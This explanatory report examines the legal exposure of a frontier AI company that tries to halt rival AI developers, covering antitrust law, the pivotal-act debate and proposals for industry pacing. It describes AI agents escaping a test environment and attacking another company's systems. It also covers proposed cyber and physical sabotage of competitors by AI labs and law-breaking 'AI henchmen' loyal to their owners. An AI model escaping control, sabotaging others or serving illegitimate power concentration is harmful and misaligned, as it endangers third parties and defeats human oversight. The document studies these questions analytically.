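# Legal exposure of a private company that acts to halt rival AI development

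## What halting a rival means and which laws apply

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. In the United States the term usually refers to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Legislators have begun to define the term by numerical thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Tam's survey of the new state laws, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The act does not require them to stop building. Several bills in Congress would add ways of suspending or shutting down dangerous systems, but none has become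 law.

A lab-led exit is a plan in which one leading AI company, rather than a government or a treaty, ends the period in which anyone might build a catastrophic AI system. To do this, the company has to halt its rivals, which means getting them to stop or greatly slow down against their will. Some writers on AI safety have argued that a company might be right to do this alone, but a company has no public authority over its competitors. A government agency that closes a laboratory acts under a statute, and a court can check whether it stayed within that statute. A company that interferes with another is subject to ordinary criminal, commercial and antitrust law (which protects competition among businesses), and good motives are seldom a defence.

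### Companies A, B and C

In a hypothetical example, American customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models. Company A, the US leader, takes $60 billion of that, a 60 percent share, and earns $90 billion worldwide. Company B, also American, takes $25 billion. Company C has its headquarters in China, does most of its business there and earns about $1 billion from American customers. Smaller firms share the rest.

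A's researchers conclude that B and C are each months from finishing a system that could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. A asks both to stop. B's researchers look at the same evidence, disagree and carry on. C does not reply. Neither B nor C breaks any law by training its model. A's belief is sincere, but a judge or prosecutor would have to act without knowing whether it is correct. The example uses a 60 percent share because courts have differed over whether a company with a share in that range has monopoly power.

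### Six ways of halting a rival

A could try to halt a rival through sabotage, threats, exclusion from the market, agreement, petitioning government, or winning customers. The purpose is the same in all six cases, so the applicable body of law depends mainly on the means A chooses.

Sabotage covers any damage to B's ability to build, such as corrupting a training run, deleting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), cutting the power to a data centre, or paying an employee to do any of these. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes unauthorized access to computers and damage to them crimes and also lets victims sue. Laws on trade secrets and the destruction of property cover much of the rest. A's market share makes no difference here, since a firm with no customers would commit the same crime. Sabotage by AI is technically plausible.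 In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight describes this as a laboratory losing control of its own model, so it was not a plot against a competitor, but a company that wanted to attack one could start from the same kind of tool.

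Which law applies to a threat depends largely on what A threatens to do. If A threatens to wreck B's computing cluster, prosecutors would look to extortion and computer crime law. Federal extortion law mostly concerns threats made to obtain money or other property, so it is a poor fit for a bare demand that B stop training. State law can be broader. New York's coercion statute, for example, covers the use of certain threats to make people give up conduct they have a right to engage in. If A instead threatens to cut B off from cloud computing that A controls, the threat is mainly an antitrust matter. A threat to report B to a regulator is closer to petitioning the government, although some state statutes also treat a threat to accuse someone of a crime as coercion.

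Exclusion means keeping B from the chips, computing capacity or customers it needs to compete. For example, A might sign contracts with every large data-centre operator that bar them from serving B. The main law here is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute of 1890. It prohibits monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by means other than a better product or ordinary business skill. The Clayton Act of 1914 has a narrower rule against sales that require the buyer not to deal with the seller's competitors. The U.S. Code limits that rule to "goods, wares, merchandise, machinery, supplies, or other commodities". This wording covers chips but probably not cloud computing, so B would have to challenge the data-centre contracts under the Sherman Act. A could also buy B and close its laboratory. The Clayton Act bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition,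 and companies planning a large merger must notify the government in advance.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements between two or more parties. If A and B both promise to slow down, they have made a pacing agreement. If A persuades a chipmaker to stop selling to B, that is also an agreement, and it may count as exclusion too. Courts condemn some agreements among competitors without inquiring into their effects (the per se rule) and weigh others for harm and benefit to competition (the rule of reason). Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a bare promise among labs to slow down as a limit on output, which courts often condemn without that weighing.

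Petitioning government includes lobbying, complaints to agencies and lawsuits. A might ask Congress for a licensing law that B cannot satisfy, or ask the Commerce Department for tighter export controls against C. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, genuine attempts to influence government do not break antitrust law, even when the petitioner means to hurt competitors. Nonprofit groups have already tried a lawsuit, asking a California state court on 12 November 2026 to freeze frontier development at five companies (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Petitioners protected from antitrust liability can still meet distrust from regulators. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express,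 *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Antitrust law exists to encourage companies to compete for customers. If A sells better models at lower prices, B may lose revenue and investors, and it has no claim against A for that. The main exception is selling below cost to drive B out. Competing for customers is a slow and unreliable way to halt a rival, since B may have backers who will fund a dangerous training run even if B has no customers.

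### Who can act against Company A

The Justice Department has the widest powers. It prosecutes federal computer crime and extortion, and it enforces the Sherman Act through civil suits and criminal charges. On 5 November 2026 it formed a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its AI cases (a presidential order now prescribes "super intelligence" as the term for AI in certain official papers). STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) names Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward as one of the task force's two leaders. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Woodward was also running the Antitrust Division that autumn, so a case against A that combined hacking with exclusive contracts could have gone to him. He had invited the frontier labs to bring him their concerns about safety cooperation, which suggests that A would at least get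 a meeting before it acted. Eslinger's *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (2026) reports that prosecutors have had guidance since December 2026 on judging the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. That would matter if some of A's employees sabotaged B without approval, because prosecutors weigh a company's compliance efforts when they decide whether to charge it.

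The FTC cannot prosecute anyone, but it can reach conduct that the Justice Department cannot. According to the FTC's overview of the antitrust laws, every Sherman Act violation also violates the FTC Act's ban on "unfair methods of competition", and the ban covers some other harmful practices too. The FTC might therefore bring a case over a scheme that fell just short of monopolization. It can also investigate a company's conduct and management, according to a memo on its powers (FTC, 2025), so it could ask for the internal papers in which A's executives discussed stopping B.

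State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, and most states have antitrust statutes of their own. A federal decision to leave A alone would not bind them, so A would still be exposed to state suits under a friendly federal administration. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, in 2026, but that a group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict that April. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes a similar sequence in Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. The department closed its investigation in June, twelve attorneys general sued in July, and the companies accepted binding commitments to those states in September.

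B can sue under the Clayton Act, which gives a claim to any person whose "business or property" an antitrust violation has injured, and has four years to do so. The federal government has the same right when it is the injured buyer, for example if a federal agency paid more, or got a worse model, because A had shut B out. Customers can sue too. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of three other labs welcomed it the same day. Six days later four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, as reported by Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that an agreed slowdown lowers the value of what subscribers pay for. They do not object to a company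 slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules. These are allegations, and it is far from clear that public statements of support amount to an agreement. The case has moved ahead, and in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

Customers who complain about a rival's exclusion must also prove that harm to the rival harmed them. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by tying it to Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but kept the case out of arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

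Foreign authorities could also act against A. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can each fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law, which for A means up to $9 billion from each. China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition inside China, so C could complain at home. European officials may also reject A's premise. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risk from AI, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

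### Penalties, damages and court orders

In a criminal case the government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the sentence can include prison. In a civil case the plaintiff asks for money or a court order and needs only to show that its claims are more likely true than not. The Sherman Act allows both kinds of case. Under the U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023), monopolizing, attempting to monopolize or conspiring to do so carries a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, with up to ten years in prison. Section 1 of the Act sets the same maximums for illegal agreements. A court may impose a fine above $100 million, up to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss, if either is larger.

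Criminal antitrust charges are nonetheless rare outside a few kinds of case. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of an archived manual for federal prosecutors, describes every Sherman Act violation as technically a felony but reserves prosecution for plain cartel conduct such as price fixing and bid rigging. The department can depart from this policy, as it did in 2022 when it obtained a guilty plea for attempted monopolization from the president of a Montana paving company. Sabotage would still expose A's executives to a much more immediate risk of prison than exclusive contracts would.

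Private damages are where the sums grow. A plaintiff who wins under the antitrust laws recovers three times its loss, known as treble damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Suppose A's contracts with data-centre operators deprive B of computing capacity for a year, and B proves that it lost $2 billion in profit:

- Treble damages to B: 3 × $2 billion = $6 billion, plus B's legal costs.
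- Maximum criminal fine, if the government also prosecuted and won: 2 × $2 billion = $4 billion, in place of $100 million.

Together that is $10 billion, or one ninth of A's worldwide revenue. Customers could add their own claims. If A and B had instead agreed to slow down, and 20 million subscribers paying $20 a month showed that they lost a tenth of the value of their subscriptions as a result, their loss over a year would be $480 million, or $1.44 billion when trebled. Each party to an illegal agreement is liable for the whole award, and federal antitrust law does not let it make the others contribute, so A might have to pay B's part as well. State attorneys general can also recover treble damages for their residents under federal law, although a court must subtract anything that duplicates an earlier award for the same injury.

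For a company that wants to halt a rival, an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, may be worse than any of these payments. A firm that expected a catastrophe might think a year's delay worth $6 billion, but an injunction would end the delay. B could sue before the damage is done, because the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs* (2024) allows a suit over "threatened loss or damage", and a judge can issue a preliminary order long before trial. Judges traditionally weigh the public interest when considering such orders, so A could try to present its evidence about B's system. If the judge was not persuaded, A would have to release the computing capacity and let B resume training, or disobey and be in contempt of court.

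## The case for a company stopping its rivals itself

The argument that a company should halt its rivals itself comes mostly from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues call the decisive step a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend), defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers used the term for events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or greatly raise the odds of a good one. The term is deliberately narrow. Curing cancer would not count, because AI development would carry on as before, and neither would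 slowing that development by 1 percent.

Some of the candidate pivotal acts on Arbital's list would not interfere with a rival. One is to use a limited AI to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that each hour gives them more than a year to work on alignment. If Company A did this, Company B would have no obvious claim against it. Another candidate does create legal trouble: preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). Most of the dispute over pivotal acts concerns acts of this kind.

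### Why the leader would have to act

MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity first needs a stable period in which to decide what it wants, and that this can't begin until someone ends the acute risk period, the years in which there is a serious chance of AI causing an irreversible catastrophe. MIRI expected this to require a new technology, and thought that a project with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) was the most likely to develop one in time. The project could be anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration. Its requirements included strong security, trustworthy leadership, a lead long enough to spend time on safety and a detailed understanding of how its system worked inside. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met these conditions.

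Yudkowsky stated the premises most starkly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving no second attempt, so one careless project is enough to cause the disaster. Restraint by the leading companies only delays this, because the necessary chips are widespread and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He guessed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so. Building a safe but weak system does not help, since a less careful competitor will build a stronger one. He concludes that while only one project or a few have AGI, one of them must use it to do something big enough to stop the rest.

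His usual example is to burn all GPUs, the graphics processing units that companies use to train AI. In the same passage he says that he does not advocate this and uses it to indicate roughly how much power the real act would need. He also says that people are unwilling to discuss any of the known pivotal acts in public. Lawyers therefore have no concrete plan to assess, although anything on the scale of the example would involve destroying other people's property in almost every country.

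The argument also assumes that governments will be too slow to stop the rival. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this case in a comment on Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), an essay that opposed companies taking such action. Wentworth pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, despite alarming demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. He thought AI would be even harder to regulate, because its worst problems are difficult to notice and there is far more money in it. If Congress needs two years to pass a licensing law and B needs only months to finish its system, the law will come too late and A will have lost its chance to stop B.

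### Critch's objections

Critch, who also works on AI safety, wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AGI companies should shut down other AGI companies by force. By force he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. He listed four:

- Cyber sabotage, such as hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data.
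- Physical sabotage, such as sending out tiny robots to find and destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone.
- Social sabotage, in which an AI generates mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means.
- Threats, in which a company demonstrates one of these powers and tells its competitors to stop or face it.

Most of this would be criminal. The media campaign is harder to place, because it comes close to petitioning.

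Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that this means the leading company must stop them itself. He argued that well before it has AGI, the company will probably develop AI abilities that surprise influential outsiders, and that it can show them what its systems do and help them regulate. He also wanted humanity to have a way of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he thought AI companies should not be the ones to plan it.

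Much of Critch's essay is about the years before any such act. A company planning one would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. These employees would find it hard to work with other institutions, and as the company grew they would start to suspect colleagues who doubted the plan. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rivals would learn of the plan from departing staff, fear for their own physical safety and race harder. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he warned chief executives that an employee willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day sneak out with a thumb drive and turn an AGI on his own employer.

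He said less about governments, but the company would presumably alienate them along with its other neighbours. His alternative relies on their help, because it is a pivotal process in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. He expected this to create less dangerous relations between AI companies and militaries than one laboratory acting alone would. He did not discuss the legal risk that a plan staff talk about for years creates evidence in the form of emails and witnesses.

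### The replies

Wentworth answered that Critch had listed the downsides of planning to act alone without comparing them with the difficulty of the alternative, joint action by governments. He thought a project that aimed to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others would react. He gave no calculation. Several orders of magnitude means at least a hundredfold, and no probability can exceed 100 percent, so his claim implies that joint action by governments had at most a 1 percent chance of success. About a year later he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his first comment, because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI development, though he still did not expect a ban.

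Yudkowsky called Critch's emergency shutdown system a fairytale and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first, as the easier task. Critch had also imagined a worldwide network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment running a rogue AI. In reply to the follow-up essay, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. A process shared among many institutions might need as much coercion as burning the GPUs, and it sounds milder partly because nobody has described it in detail. Critch's example does not address this problem. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one reader objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," since people who favour acting alone have usually given up on persuading the United Nations or similar bodies.

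The advocates also had trouble explaining what a successful team would do after it destroyed the chips. One commenter on Critch's first essay argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy, and that countries would then rebuild their factories in an angrier and more competitive world. A defender of pivotal acts agreed that melting the GPUs would not be enough unless the team could also prevent new ones. He suggested tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs and are very hard to eradicate, or propaganda written by AI, though he did not claim that either was a good plan. In each case the company would have to keep controlling what everyone else may build, which is a large part of the work of a world government, without any legal authority to do it.

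Another reply on the forum suggested deterrence. A company with a safe and superior AI could announce that it will shut down other systems only if they try to harm many people. This breaks fewer norms than a preventive attack, but it assumes that the company could spot the dangerous system and stop it in time. People who share Yudkowsky's premises do not believe that.

### Is the winner beyond the law?

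Some people think legal exposure hardly matters to these plans, because a company with overwhelming AI could ignore any court. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, explains in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence how this could happen. She estimates that the top companies are within a few months of each other, but AI that speeds up AI research would turn the same gap into a much larger difference in ability. If company A leads company B by four months and its AI then makes its research ten times faster, A will have made forty months of progress at the old pace by the time B reaches the point where A is now. The police and the armed forces might then depend on A's systems to defend them against everyone else's, or A might keep its best models to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra warns against this outcome and argues that private companies should not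 have the power of nation states.

A would have impunity only once its advantage was secure. Until then it would have to recruit people, make plans and build tools in a country with working courts, and federal law punishes even a conspiracy to damage computers. A would also still need chips, electricity and data centres from firms that obey court orders. A's executives would find it hard to know when they were safe, and they would face an ordinary prosecution if they acted even a month too early.

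A would also need its staff to cooperate. More than a thousand AI company employees joined the 2026 calls for a possible industry slowdown, according to MIRI. Some of them might share A's fear of B, but people who speak out against their own industry may also refuse an order to attack a competitor, or report it. Staff become less of a check on A as AI does more of the work. *Law-Following AI* describes "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owner and treat the law only as a risk to manage. A henchman would avoid many crimes, but it would commit one whenever the expected gain to its owner outweighed the risk. People obey the law partly out of respect for it, so a company staffed by henchmen could be more lawless than one staffed by humans.

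The scholars propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should have to build agents that refuse illegal orders even from their owners. They care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and they would allow an agent to take some legal risks. For some uses, people would have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. The proposal leaves a gap for Company A, because the scholars think their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power and are unsure how far the requirement should extend beyond such high-stakes settings. Cotra's version would require AI companies in particular to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for a chief executive to secretly train a model to do otherwise. The companies would also have to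 sell any model they use internally, and a third party would check that they complied.

AI companies have already adopted part of this voluntarily. The scholars found that frontier developers were instructing their agents to follow the law. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This rule could hinder an executive who wanted to use Claude against a rival, but Anthropic can change it. Training does not guarantee obedience either, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A model that did reliably obey the law would refuse to carry out an illegal pivotal act even if its owner was right about the danger, unless it accepted a defence of necessity, the claim that the crime prevented a greater harm.

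### What MIRI advocates now

MIRI has moved away from the plan it described in 2017. Readers discussing its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* noted that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that one aim was an international agreement among the major governments. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, they predict that everyone will die if "any company or group" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. The prediction covers a company that stops its rivals as well as the rivals themselves. The 2017 plan needed a project that could build AGI safely, and if nobody can do that, the leader has no safe system with which to stop the others.

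MIRI (2025) wrote in its fundraising appeal that the world needs to stop the race to superintelligence and that this will take international coordination. In May, MIRI (2026) again supported an international ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) gives the details, proposing legal prohibitions on dangerous AI research and several ways to check that countries comply. Governments would impose the prohibitions and carry out the inspections, so a company's role would be to obey. Yudkowsky has also called for military strikes on rogue data centres, but by states rather than companies.

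Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist. Wentworth's doubts about governments therefore remain a serious problem for MIRI's current plan. MIRI has tried to show that the obstacles are smaller than people assume, for example in a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of engaging on AI governance. Anyone who concludes from Wentworth's doubts that a company should act instead now has to explain how that company would build a safe AGI, which MIRI's leaders no longer think anyone can do with current methods.

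## Three views on how far companies may go within the law

Most of the public argument in 2026, among executives, antitrust enforcers and their critics, was about whether the leading AI companies may agree to slow down together, and whether they need the government's permission first. These proposals are milder than a pivotal act because Company A would try to reach a deal with Company B, or ask officials to set limits for both, instead of attacking B.

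### The law already allows safety work

Under President Biden, Jonathan Kanter ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and Lina Khan chaired the FTC. Both sued some of the largest technology companies, and neither thinks AI companies need an exemption. Mondaq reports Kanter's view that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no special treatment because "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work." Khan wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and argued that existing law already deals with dangerous and defective products.

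This is a strong position. A can delay its own model without asking anyone, and it can warn B about a danger it has found. If B releases a harmful product anyway, regulators and injured customers can take B to court, whether or not B agreed to anything. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Khan also thinks the FTC could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively. But lawsuits over defective products usually follow an injury, which is too late if the injury is the catastrophe A fears.

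Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official who offered to meet the labs, cited as a precedent a 2014 joint statement by his department and the FTC on companies that share information about cyberattacks. The agencies said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant sharing technical details, such as attack signatures and defenses, rather than prices, output or business plans. By analogy, A could tell B how one of its models escaped a test environment. The department was also considering new guidance on AI safety.

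According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver (a government promise not to apply antitrust law to certain conduct) for the three to talk about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly supported slowing down. In July he told reporters that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. His support does not show whether he thinks the companies could lawfully agree to slow down without a waiver.

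David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, takes the broadest view of what the law allows. Clubic, a French technology site, reports his argument that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He believes the law protects them as ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that competitors accept because a legitimate joint project needs them. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, is less confident. He thinks the labs have left themselves few options by presenting the slowdown itself as the goal, when they could have announced joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow.

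Bergmayer's advice shows a gap in the case for relying on existing law. Kanter, Woodward and Lehane were mainly defending conversations and technical cooperation, but Mondaq warns that an agreement between A and B to train their next models more slowly comes much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

### Companies need the state's permission

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US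 government support international work on the technical tools and oversight that would let the world control the speed of AI development.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this helped the organisers collect so many names, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act.

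The pressure that the employees described shows up in A's revenue. If A delays its next model by a year, B does not, and a third of A's American customers move to B, A loses $20 billion. If B delays too, those customers have less reason to leave. Both companies might prefer a joint delay to a race, but neither wants to delay first. Antitrust enforcers see the same facts differently, because the threat of losing $20 billion normally makes A improve its products.

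Amodei took the argument further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was not proposing to stop training. His plan has three steps:

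- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

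The antitrust difficulty lies in the second step. Holland & Knight explain that the companies might agree on checkpoints, requiring a model with a certain dangerous ability to pass certain safety tests before they develop it further. They might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this is "legally challenging, and will require government support", and wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

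It is unclear whether the waiver would let companies agree on limits or only discuss them. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes a request to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes permission to agree on such limits. If A and B could only talk, each would still have to decide separately what to do, and the $20 billion problem would remain.

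Amodei would rather have regulation, because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Since laws take time to pass, he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Felstead had already argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is demonstrably beneficial (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent it (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

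Reassurance from officials would not remove that risk. Agency guidance describes how the agency intends to use its discretion, and Mondaq notes that it may persuade a court but cannot create a legal exemption. Private plaintiffs could still sue, as four AI subscribers did within a week of Amodei's essay. A company that wants certainty therefore needs Congress to pass an exemption, and one has already been proposed.

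On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. If a regulator sets the limit, A and B don't have to agree on anything, so much of the antitrust problem disappears. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which needed no waiver.

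Amodei's strategy differs from a lab-led exit. He wrote that his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### The companies are protecting their position

The suspicion that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, voiced in September rests on the combined effect of the two requests. New regulation makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, and an antitrust exemption lets the established ones compete less with each other. Ferguson said that the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set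 the policy. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express, so A could not count on a waiver.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, was harsher. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called the request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the firms that would receive the waiver. He argued that the rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Lawmakers have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

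Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains that a company that voluntarily accepts a costly rule gains nothing over its competitors until the state imposes the same rule on them. The cost then falls hardest on whoever is least able to pay. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, about 0.2 percent of A's worldwide revenue but 20 percent for a challenger with revenue of $1 billion. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which protects small firms, but a challenger would have to start paying just as it caught up with A.

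Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but he points out that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that embedded evaluators would work without a legal requirement behind them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001.

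The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the danger is real, and a rule that enriches Anthropic can still prevent a disaster. Some of Amodei's later proposals are also odd for a company seeking protection. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness and states to be free to pass stricter laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, which is close to what Karpf says. Even *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which calls the exemption request "a ruse", suggests a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

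### What the Chamber of Commerce's panel said

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that most panellists opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan.

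Panellists who opposed an exemption gave different reasons. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that they would not protect the public on their own. A third worried about asking courts or agencies to weigh safety against competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a reason for engineers to avoid competing on price. At least one panellist was open to an exemption and feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated without one, or without at least some guidance.

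The Chamber chose the panel and wrote the summary. It also asked the experts to react to two positions, one of which combined "an exemption or guidance", although these give companies very different protection. The answers are good evidence that antitrust specialists dislike exemptions, but weaker evidence that a slowdown would be legal now, because experts who said current law can handle "legitimate cooperation" may not have decided that a joint slowdown is legitimate.

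### Questions that divide all four views

A fourth group wants a company to act alone. They justify this entirely by A's safety motive, since wrecking B's computers to win its customers would be an ordinary crime. Lawyers disagree about how much that motive would help even in a milder case. Lawrence thinks preventing a catastrophe promotes competition, so A's purpose would strengthen its defence. Bergmayer says antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever the companies intended, and Ferguson distrusts the motive itself.

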